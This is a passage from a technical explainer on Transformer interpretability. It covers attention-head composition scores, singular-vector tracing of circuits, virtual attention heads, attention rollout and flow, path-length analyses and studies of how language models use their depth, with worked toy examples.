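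Each of these products acts within a single position. A signal must pass through a head to reach a neuron at another position. The matrix for that route is W_in W_OV^h W_E for tokens or W_in W_OV^h W_out for earlier neurons. A neuron therefore has one set of incoming weights for its own position and another set for each head. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolution, which in image-recognition networks gives a neuron one set of weights for each relative position in the picture. With frozen attention, a head that always attends to the previous token works exactly like one offset of a convolution. Other heads attend to something like "the previous verb" instead of a fixed offset.

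### Composition scores

Heads *compose* when a later head k reads what an earlier head h wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether k uses what it reads to compute its queries, keys or values. V-composition joins the two heads into a *virtual attention head*, which is the two-head term of the path expansion. Q- and K-composition change where k attends.

To measure composition, they use the complete QK and OV matrices, which are unaffected by the trade-off between W_O and W_V, and they divide by the norms to remove the overall scale:

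- Q-composition: ‖(W_QK^k)^T W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^k‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)
- K-composition: ‖W_QK^k W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^k‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV^k W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_OV^k‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)

The transpose in the first line is there because W_QK takes the query side on its left and the key side on its right.

In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the two heads have these OV matrices and this product:

W_1 = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], W_2 = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], W_2 W_1 = [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

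The norms of W_1, W_2 and W_2 W_1 are 1, 2 and 2, so the V-composition score is 2 / (2 · 1) = 1. If we replace head 2 with a head that reads the first coordinate instead of the second, W_3 = [[2, 0], [0, 0]], the product W_3 W_1 and the score are both zero, because head 1 writes only to the second coordinate.

### The score expected by chance

Real scores fall between these extremes, and comparing them with the score expected from two unrelated heads helps to interpret them. We can calculate this baseline using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction, multiplies by a number called a singular value, and writes along one direction. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. The squared norm of the matrix is the sum of its squared singular values.

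Let the later matrix M have singular values s_i and reading directions v_i, and let the earlier matrix N have singular values t_j and writing directions u_j. Then

‖M N‖² = Σ_i Σ_j s_i² t_j² (v_i · u_j)².

If N has a random orientation relative to M, each u_j is a random unit vector in the d dimensions of the stream. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average of (v_i · u_j)² is 1/d. The average of ‖M N‖² is therefore ‖M‖² ‖N‖² / d, which makes the mean squared score 1/d. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this gives a root-mean-square score of about 0.036. In the toy example, d is 2, and the squared scores of the two possible readers, 1 and 0, average 1/2.

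The chance level is the same for every rank, but the highest possible score is not. Only a pair of rank-one matrices can score 1. If two heads have 64 equal singular values each, and one reads exactly the 64 directions that the other writes, the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125, even though the two are perfectly aligned.

Trained heads are not randomly oriented either. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings and unembeddings use a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, leaving most of the rest for communication between layers. Two heads that work mainly in the same heavily used dimensions could score above chance without exchanging any specific information. Heads also can't all use separate subspaces, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and its 768-dimensional stream has room for only 12 separate subspaces of 64 dimensions.

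### The corrected 2021 diagram

The best-known use of these scores contained an error. Elhage and colleagues diagrammed composition in a two-layer attention-only model, after subtracting an estimate of the score for random matrices of the same shapes. The only significant composition in the diagram was K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies what followed it. Co-author Chris Olah later published a correction.

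Their software sped up calculations on low-rank matrices by reordering products. Reordering preserves the non-zero eigenvalues, which are used in the test for copying heads, but it can change the Frobenius norm, and the software reordered products for that calculation too. For the toy matrices, W_3 W_1 is zero, but W_1 W_3 = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] has norm 2, so reversing the order changes the score from 0 to 1.

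For K-composition, the intended quantity was ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The software moved matrices from one end of the product to the other and computed, for instance, ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖. This also compares the directions the later head reads to form its queries with those the earlier head reads to form its values. These directions must match in an induction head, because it compares the present token with a token that the earlier head has moved. The faulty score therefore picked out induction heads very strongly and filtered out other composition.

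K-composition with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected diagram as in the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected no other diagram, but the model has more composition than the original text suggested.

### What a large virtual weight leaves open

A virtual weight describes a connection the model could use, but whether a signal passes along it depends on the input. In the toy example, the score between heads 1 and 2 is 1 for every input, yet for the token (0, 1) head 1 writes nothing, so the connection carries no signal.

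V-composition also depends on the heads' attention patterns. If head h writes at the third token and head k doesn't attend to that token, their V-composition contributes nothing from that position, however large the product of their matrices.

A layer in between can also remove the signal. Suppose a head with OV matrix D = [[0, 0], [0, −1]] sits between heads 1 and 2 and subtracts whatever it finds in the second coordinate. For the token (1, 0), head 1 still writes (0, 1), but D writes (0, −1), and head 2 finds nothing to read. The virtual weight between heads 1 and 2 has not changed, because it doesn't involve D. The cancellation shows up in the path expansion as an extra path:

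| Path | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, then head 2 | W_2 W_1 x | (2, 0) |
| Head 1, then D, then head 2 | W_2 D W_1 x | (−2, 0) |

Elhage and colleagues found hints in the weights of trained models that some components delete information from the residual stream. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, so when they are active they reduce what activated them. Some attention heads have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the present token, which would have a similar effect. Deletion may free space in a crowded stream. The researchers note that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, and the weights alone are not enough to determine whether that is the case.

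A virtual weight near zero between heads h and k rules out only a direct connection. Head h can still affect head k through a component between them that reads h's output and writes output that k reads.

### Splitting the product by singular vectors

In larger models, composition scores between whole heads are a poor guide even to connections that researchers have confirmed by other means. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the heads responsible in 2022. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and mover heads, which copy a name to the output, then attend less to "John". *Talking Heads* found that pairs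 of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The decomposition above suggests why. The squared score between two heads is an average of the squared scores of the earlier head's 64 rank-one pieces, weighted by their squared singular values. If all singular values are equal and the later head reads one piece perfectly and the other 63 at chance, that one piece scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level of 0.036, but the whole head scores only 0.039.

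When Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces separately, the known connections stood out. One piece of the inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a composition score with the mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average of the head's other pieces. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece, and the duplicate-token head 3.0 was connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces. But they found no outliers for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, so not every connection is limited to one or two pieces.

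They then edited the weights to test whether the model uses these channels. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-scoring piece of one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only that piece in each inhibition head lowered the average difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. A later head therefore does not necessarily read an earlier head's strongest output.

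The same channel helps the model keep track of items in a list. In one test, GPT-2 small had to name the item missing from the second of two lists. Setting three of the inhibition pieces to values chosen for the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three items from 64% to 86%.

They also used the scores to search for unknown connections to mover head 9.9. The strongest connection came from a piece of head 8.3, but removing that piece changed the attention difference on the IOI task by less than 0.01. On web text, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next, and it may signal which words the mover head should copy. Steering the model along the piece's direction shifted the mover head's attention slightly on average, but inconsistently. A high score was a good reason to investigate the pair, but it wasn't enough to determine the connection's function.

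### Following the signals in a given text

Which pieces matter can be determined for each text by including the actual stream vectors. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the attention score between positions i and j into 64 terms, one for each rank-one piece of W_QK:

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j).

Here u_k and v_k are the directions that piece k compares on the query and key sides, and σ_k is its singular value. To separate signal from noise, the method sets aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and counts the rest as signal. If the terms are 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so only the 6 is signal. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually consisted of 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one. The duplicate-token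 head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that the largest contributions often come from terms with some of the smallest singular values. The concentration on a few terms emerged during training in Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. It disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it depends on the particular directions the head has learned.

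Franco and Crovella used the signal terms to trace connections backwards. For a head that put more than half its attention on one token, they measured how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions. They kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70% of the total, then repeated the procedure from those heads. They started from three mover heads on 256 IOI prompts. After they filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads belonged to the 2022 circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads.

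Removing the signal on a traced connection nearly always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better, although these edits barely changed the stream vectors. The effect sometimes depended on whether the researchers changed the signal where the earlier head wrote it or only where the later head read it. They attribute this partly to components in between that alter the signal and partly to other heads that also read it.

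This first version traced the raw attention scores, but the softmax output depends only on the differences between them. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore looked for the signals without which a head would not attend to a given token. They replaced the softmax with a linear measure, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other available tokens (described in their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*).

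The latest version, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), works with the softmax itself. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. On the IOI task, this reduced the average number of edges in the resulting graphs from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used only one singular direction.

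Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal based on the texts in which it was strongest, and a judge model to check the description against those texts and random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description passes if it fits the texts with the strongest signal significantly better than the random ones, so it may still be incomplete.

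The traces also show that one connection can carry different signals in different sentences. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for IOI prompts form two groups based on the order of the names. When the correct name comes second in the opening pair, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", the mover head 9.9 relies on a signal that marks the second item of a pair. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A composition score for the two connected heads cannot show this difference because it is computed once from the weights.

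The new method also removes an obstacle that Merullo and colleagues had reported. Many recent models encode position by rotating queries and keys (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), so the matrix between a query and a key depends on the distance between the tokens. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the stream vectors instead, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. Their method can identify a signal that an MLP layer wrote, but it still cannot identify what caused the layer to write it.

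### Predicting circuits from virtual weights

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes, to recognise which connections count instead of choosing a rule for this. Its inputs were the component graphs of small Transformers, where each edge carried its virtual weight's effect in both directions. Applying the virtual weight to the writer's activations gives the message that arrives at the reader. Applying its transpose to the gradient at the reader shows how sensitive the result is to changes in the writer's activations. They computed the messages for an ordinary prompt and for an altered one, so the graph network could detect whether a connection was active as well as whether it existed.

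If two edges enter the same component, the effect of changing both can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. For small changes, the difference is approximately m_1^T Q m_2, where m_1 and m_2 are the changes in the two messages and Q holds the second derivatives of the task measure. A separate score for each edge cannot always capture this difference, which is a reason to let edges exchange information. In the version selected by cross-validation, each edge of the component graph becomes a node, and two nodes are neighbours if one edge can directly follow the other in a path.

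The researchers trained the network on 25 pairs of models and tasks and tested it on 16 others. The circuits were known in advance because the models were trained to carry out specific short programs. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the network's median was 0.946. The median fell only to 0.926 when the edges could not exchange information, so most of the accuracy came from the features of individual edges.

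A second method used fixed features computed from the model's weights and reached a median of 0.950. It fits a new scoring network for each model and task by masking edges and checking whether the output stays the same. This requires no known circuits but does require running the model, so the result does not mean that weights alone identify a circuit.

These test models are unusually favourable to virtual weights. They have no normalisation layers, so the product describes each connection exactly. In an ordinary Transformer, a connection's strength also varies with the text. The test models are also small. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in the component graph of GPT-2 small.

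## Chains of heads and the contribution of long paths

When V-composition joins an earlier head h to a later head k, their term in the path expansion has the same form as a single head's, with A^k A^h as the attention pattern and W_OV^k W_OV^h as the OV matrix. The pair therefore moves information much as a single head would, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a virtual attention head. Longer chains work the same way, so every path through two or more heads is a virtual head. Long paths vastly outnumber short ones in a deep model, but several studies since 2016 have concluded that the short ones account for most of the effect.

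### The pattern of a virtual head

Each entry of the combined pattern is a sum over the positions where the information could stop on the way:

(A^k A^h)_ij = Σ_m A^k_im A^h_mj.

Head h carries information from position j to position m, and head k carries it on to i. Suppose both heads put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the present one. The virtual head then has these weights:

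| Source token | Stop on the way | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two back | previous token | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Previous | previous or present token | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Present | present token | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

The virtual head attends mainly to the token two back, although neither of its component heads attends there. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever useful information that token offers. Chains can also combine more abstract patterns. If h copies the subject of each clause to the clause's other words, and k attends to the previous clause, the pair attends to the previous clause's subject.

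Virtual heads are also plentiful. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 chains of two. Elhage and colleagues think virtual heads could suit small tasks that need far less capacity than a whole head provides, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. However, virtual heads have no weights of their own. Each head in this model belongs to 132 chains of two, so training cannot adjust one chain without changing many others.

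### Attention rollout and attention flow

More than a year before the 2021 framework, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiplied attention patterns for a different purpose, to estimate how much each input token contributes to a vector in a high layer. That layer's attention weights are a poor guide because the vectors it attends to already mix information from many tokens.

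Their first method, *attention rollout*, averages the heads in each layer into one pattern, gives the residual connection an equal share, and multiplies the layers together. For two layers,

(½ A_2 + ½ Id)(½ A_1 + ½ Id) = ¼ (Id + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1).

The four terms are the four kinds of path in a two-layer model. Rollout is therefore a path expansion in which every OV matrix is the identity. With the previous-token heads above, it assigns a weight of 0.2025 to the token two positions back, 0.495 to the previous token and 0.3025 to the current token.

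*Attention flow* treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can pass between a high-layer vector and an input token. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the single route to the token two back has two pipes of capacity 0.45, so the flow is 0.45. The previous token has two separate routes, each with a narrowest pipe of 0.45, so the total flow is 0.9. The flow to the present token is 0.55. These flows need not sum to one, because the method computes each one separately.

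Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced the word with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this importance was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage was much smaller on a pretrained model adapted to judge sentiment, where the three correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark in which the correct relevance of each word is independent of the network.

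Both methods also ignore what the heads write, so a head with an OV matrix of zero would receive as much credit as one that copies every token perfectly. Elhage and colleagues note that heads in real models sometimes attend to a default token when they find no match, and that the value vector there is small. Rollout counts this as a large transfer of information, although the head moves almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight in their diagrams by the length of the value vector at the source.

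### Measuring the loss by path length

The OV matrices do enter a method that Elhage and colleagues devised to find how much the paths of each length improve a model's predictions. Even if every virtual head is unimportant by itself, thousands of them might matter together. Deleting them directly is impossible, since a virtual head is not a separate part of the network, but one can remove all paths above a given length by running the model several times:

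1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with these patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Each head reads the stream and its new output is saved, but the stream receives the output saved on the previous run.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition admits paths that are one head longer.

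The token (1, 0) in the earlier two-head example shows why this works. Head 1 copies the first coordinate into the second, and head 2 writes twice the second coordinate into the first.

| Frozen run | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Final stream | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | length 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | lengths 0 and 1 |
| Third | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | lengths 0, 1 and 2 |

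On the second run, head 2 reads what head 1 has written and computes (2, 0), but this output doesn't enter the stream until the third run. The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of one path length. For an attention-only model with 12 layers, 13 runs are enough to sort all 2.3 × 10^13 paths into 13 groups by length, because the normal run already gives the loss with every path included.

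In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, paths through two heads had only a small marginal effect. The method used to measure this does not use composition scores, so the later correction to the composition diagram does not affect the result. They concluded that anyone studying such a model should concentrate on single heads, especially those in the second layer, but speculated that virtual heads may be much more important in larger models.

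The order of the runs also affects how much credit each length receives. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, their logits start equal, and the short paths and the long paths each raise the correct token's logit by 2. The loss starts at 0.69, falls to 0.13 when the short paths are added, and falls to 0.02 when the long ones are added next. The short paths get credit for 0.57 and the long ones for 0.11, although both contribute equally to the logit. Adding the long paths first would swap these credits. When short and long paths both raise the correct token's logit, a method that always adds the short ones first will understate the contribution of the long ones.

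Large effects can also be misleading. In the earlier example of a head that deletes information, a path of length two contributed (2, 0) and a path of length three contributed (−2, 0). The runs would show a large change at both lengths, even though the two paths cancel in the full model.

### Residual networks as ensembles

The claim that short paths dominate comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied networks whose modules add their output to their input, as Transformer layers do. A path can enter or skip each module, so a network with n modules has 2^n paths. They proposed that these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are combined.

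They first deleted or reordered parts of trained networks and measured the error. In a conventional 15-layer network, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference. Deleting more modules or swapping their order increased the error smoothly, as removing members of an ensemble would. With 10 modules deleted, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network of this size.

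These lesions remove a larger share of long paths than of short ones. Deleting 10 of 54 modules leaves 34% of the paths that pass through five modules, 1.5% of those through 17, and about 0.04% of those through 27, half the network. A network that still works after the deletion can evidently do without most of its long paths. But the lesions remove short and long paths together, so the results do not establish which ones caused the rise in error.

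Veit and colleagues then measured the gradient, which training uses to update each weight. They sampled individual paths, sent the gradient back along each, and measured its size at the input. The size shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules in the path. To get the total gradient from paths of each length, they multiplied the average size by the number of such paths. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

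As a check, they trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 modules active in each batch, which gave path lengths close to those that had carried the gradient. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore did not need the longest paths, though the trained network may still have used them, since all 54 modules were available when it was tested.

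"Path" also has a looser meaning here than in an attention-only model with frozen patterns. The modules are nonlinear, so applying one to a sum of inputs does not generally give the sum of its outputs for each input. The network's output therefore does not split exactly into one term per path, although its gradient does.

### Rank collapse

Dong and colleagues found a reason to expect long paths to contribute little in attention-only networks. Each head averages over positions, and repeated averaging tends to make the vectors at all positions alike. They measured the remaining differences by the *residual* (unrelated to the residual stream), which is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting single vector from every position. When the residual is zero, every position has the same vector, so the array of vectors has rank one.

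For a stack of L layers with one head each and no skip connections, they proved the bound

‖res(output)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(input)‖^(3^L),

where the constant c depends on the size of the weights. If c = 1 and the input's residual is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 10^−8 after three. Each layer cubes the residual. It enters the attention scores twice, through the queries and the keys, and enters the values once. As the vectors become more alike, so do the rows of the attention pattern, and the head then mixes the positions even more thoroughly.

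Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, and the differences between positions rapidly collapsed in all three models. With skip connections, the direct path always preserves these differences. The researchers inferred from this that attention networks rely heavily on short paths and behave like ensembles of shallow networks.

The proof does not quite establish this for the terms of the path expansion. It applies to a network in which every attention pattern comes from vectors that have already lost their differences. In a network with skip connections, the patterns along a long path come from the full residual stream, which has not collapsed, so they can remain sharp. For example, if a path passes through 12 of the previous-token heads described above, about 89% of its combined attention falls on the tokens 10 to 12 places back. The path has not collapsed,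 because different positions still receive information from different tokens.

Dong and colleagues also tested paths directly, on three tasks. One model memorised random labels for sentences, one sorted letters, and one found which points in a set lie on its convex hull, the boundary of the smallest convex shape containing them all. Each model had six layers with two or three heads. After normal training, they sampled random paths of one length, added the paths' outputs, and made predictions from the sum alone. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the direct path was useless, presumably because these tasks need information from other positions.

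Sampling a fixed number of paths of each length puts longer paths at a disadvantage. A model with six layers of two heads each has 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four, so a sample of 12 could contain every path of length one but only a twentieth of those of length four. The test also measures what each group of paths can do alone, whereas training adjusted the model to use the sum of all paths.

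### A path that fails alone but helps the sum

A path can be useless by itself and still improve the result. In *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) constructed an example using a network with two layers of two heads. The network has no skip connections, so it has four paths, each passing through one head per layer. The task was to classify sequences of 30 noisy observations of a system that switches between two hidden states. The probability of switching at each step is 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other.

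In each layer, the researchers set the queries and keys of one head by hand to suit the task, and those of the other head at random. The path through the two hand-set heads reached about 94% accuracy by itself. Each of the other three paths scored about 50%, which is chance. Two of these made the network worse when combined with the first path, but the third made it better, particularly when the observations were noisier.

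A path that carries no information about the answer can still help by cancelling noise in another path. Suppose a good path outputs the signal plus some noise, s + n, and a helpful path outputs only the noise, n. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s. In the trained network, the weights of the good and helpful paths were strongly anti-correlated, which is consistent with this cancellation.

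The theory behind the experiment describes how a network learns such combinations. Let ξ^π be the input after the attention patterns along path π have mixed its positions, before any value weights act on it. The network's prediction for a new example depends on how similar that example is to each training example, and the theory gives this similarity as

K(x, x') = (1/P) Σ_π Σ_π' U_ππ' C_ππ'(x, x'),

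where P is the number of paths. C_ππ' compares ξ^π for one example with ξ^π' for the other, and U_ππ' is the overlap between the learned weights of the two paths. In an infinitely wide network, U is proportional to the identity matrix, so every path counts equally and no pair of different paths contributes. In a network of finite width trained on many examples, U can suppress harmful paths and exploit pairs that work well together. A path's value therefore depends partly on its entries with other paths, which no test of single paths can measure.

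The theory also helped to find heads that a model could do without. Tiberi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of four heads each to match images, and scored each head by adding up the absolute values of the entries of U for the paths through it. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which contained 25% of the parameters, barely reduced accuracy on the kind of images used in training and slightly improved it on a different kind.

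However, all the paths in this network have the same length, so we cannot use it to compare short and long paths directly. Every attention pattern is also computed directly from the raw input, so no head can influence where another attends. The network is still a counterexample to one step in the argument for short paths, the claim that a group of paths contributes nothing to the whole if it scores at chance on its own.

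### How large language models use their depth

Studies of large language models have mostly tested layers rather than individual paths. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. They used ten school mathematics problems for most of these tests. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but changed the final prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The later layers therefore seem to make important but largely independent contributions.

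This suggests that chains build up in the first half of the model and then pass through few of the remaining layers. The effective paths would be shorter than the network's full depth, but not necessarily short. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens also had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, except for some layers near the top. The information that later tokens use from earlier ones therefore comes mostly from the first half.

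Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct connections between layers by subtracting one layer's contribution from a later layer's input, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. For effects on later tokens, most pairs of layers interacted little, but a few interacted strongly, and the layers in these pairs were not always close together. Such pairs might be part of mechanisms like induction heads. The measurement does not distinguish V-composition from Q- or K-composition, or from the effects of MLP layers, so it is not evidence for virtual attention heads in particular.

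If models used long chains to solve problems step by step, harder problems should involve deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues did not find this for harder mathematics or for questions requiring more steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure was where layers switch from mainly cancelling what is in the residual stream to mainly reinforcing it. On school mathematics, this switch came 75% of the way through the smallest instruction-tuned model and 73% through the largest. Models trained to reason at length did not use more of their depth per token, which suggests that they do better by writing out more steps.

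These percentages depend heavily on the measure. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on the same problems, the three measures that Hu and colleagues used put the transition at 73%, 91% and 94% of the depth. Results can also vary by task. For one small reasoning model, a measure based on early predictions gave layers 20, 24 and 1 on three different tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

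Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, revived the ensemble reading with a numerical prediction. If each of ℓ layers makes a similar estimate with an independent error, averaging the estimates makes the squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which were trained to study how loss depends on size. The depth term fell as ℓ^(−1.2 ± 0.3), which is consistent with 1/ℓ.

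A power law can also arise when each layer takes a small step along a smooth course. Liu and colleagues argue against this explanation because successive layers changed the stream in only weakly related directions. When small test networks learned a smooth process, the exponent was near 1 early in training but rose to about 3 with more training. The first and last layers of the language models differed from the rest. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first and last layers turned the stream vector by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Averaging could therefore describe the middle layers without describing the whole model.

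Measures based on the similarity of successive stream vectors need a careful baseline. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, defined a statistic that equals the number of layers L if the states of the stream are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. They calculated that it equals 2L/(L + 1) for a network in which every layer writes something entirely new. This is only 1.94 for 32 layers, because each state still contains everything written before it. Fifteen of the 16 language models they measured were 20–44% below this baseline, mostly because the layers' updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn that even these low values are not evidence that a model leaves its depth unused.

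The same caution applies to the angles that Liu and colleagues measured. If every layer added a vector of equal length at right angles to all earlier ones, the layer after the first l would turn the stream by arctan(1/√l), which is 45 degrees after one layer and 11 degrees after 25. Doubling the depth would then reduce the average angle by about 30%. Liu and colleagues found that it roughly halved, so on these assumptions accumulation accounts for only part of the decrease.

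### Short paths can depend on deep computation

Path length also does not count the computation that produced the attention patterns. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the loss measurement identified single heads in the second layer as important, and their paths have length one. Some of these are induction heads, which can find the right token only because a first-layer head has moved information about the preceding token. The measurement freezes their patterns at the values from the full model, so the first-layer head still determines where they attend, even on runs that exclude every path of length two.

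The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small uses a longer sequence of heads. The inhibition heads read the duplicate-token heads' signal through their values, and the mover heads read the inhibition heads' output through their queries. A duplicate-token head and an inhibition head together form a virtual attention head, but its main effect is on the mover heads' attention patterns. Once those patterns are frozen, the correct name can travel from its embedding through a single mover head to the logits. The expansion counts this as a path of length one, although choosing the name took at least three heads in succession.

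The results on path length therefore concern how far information travels through OV matrices with the attention patterns held fixed. A small contribution from two-head paths is evidence against V-composition in that model, but it does not measure Q- or K-composition. Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers, which does capture changes in the attention patterns, and found considerable dependence between layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. A path expansion can include this dependence only if it expands the attention scores as well as the logits.

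## Paths into attention scores and the induction head

The expansion of the logits leaves out the first layer's influence on where second-layer heads attend. To include it, one can expand the attention scores before the softmax.

### A sum over pairs of paths

Let x_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and let y_i = Σ_m A^h_im W_OV^h x_m be what a first-layer head h writes there. If h is the only head in its layer, the stream vector at position i is x_i + y_i. A second-layer head k then gives destination i and source j the score

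(x_i + y_i)^T W_QK^k (x_j + y_j).

The left bracket forms the query and the right bracket forms the key. Multiplying out gives four terms:

| Sides that pass through head h | Term | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | x_i^T W_QK^k x_j | none |
| Query side only | y_i^T W_QK^k x_j | Q |
| Key side only | x_i^T W_QK^k y_j | K |
| Both | y_i^T W_QK^k y_j | Q and K |

Each term combines one path into the query with one path into the key, so the score is a sum over pairs of paths. If the first layer has 12 heads, a second-layer head has 13 paths into the query and 13 into the key, which gives 169 pairs. A head in the twelfth layer of an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has about 3 × 10^24 pairs.

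Elhage and colleagues write every such term in the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q says which positions the query side has gathered information from, and A_k says the same for the key side. W is a table of token pairs that says how much each pair of gathered tokens adds to the score. Written out, a term is

Σ_m Σ_n (A_q)_im (A_k)_jn W[token m, token n].

If the query or key side skips the first layer, its attention pattern is the identity, and it contributes only the token at its own position. The term in which only the key side passes through first-layer head h is therefore Id ⊗ A^h ⊗ (W_E^T W_QK^k W_OV^h W_E). Each term in an attention score has two position factors, one for the query path and one for the key path, while a logit term has only one because it follows a single path.

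The table in the key-side term is itself a chain of virtual weights:

W = (W_Q^k W_E)^T (W_K^k W_O^h) (W_V^h W_E).

The middle bracket connects the earlier head's output to the later head's keys. The outer brackets connect the vocabulary to the later head's queries and the earlier head's values.

### The induction head, step by step

Given the tokens A B C A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed the earlier A. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the mechanism using three separate parts of the residual stream, which hold the present token, the previous token and the prediction.

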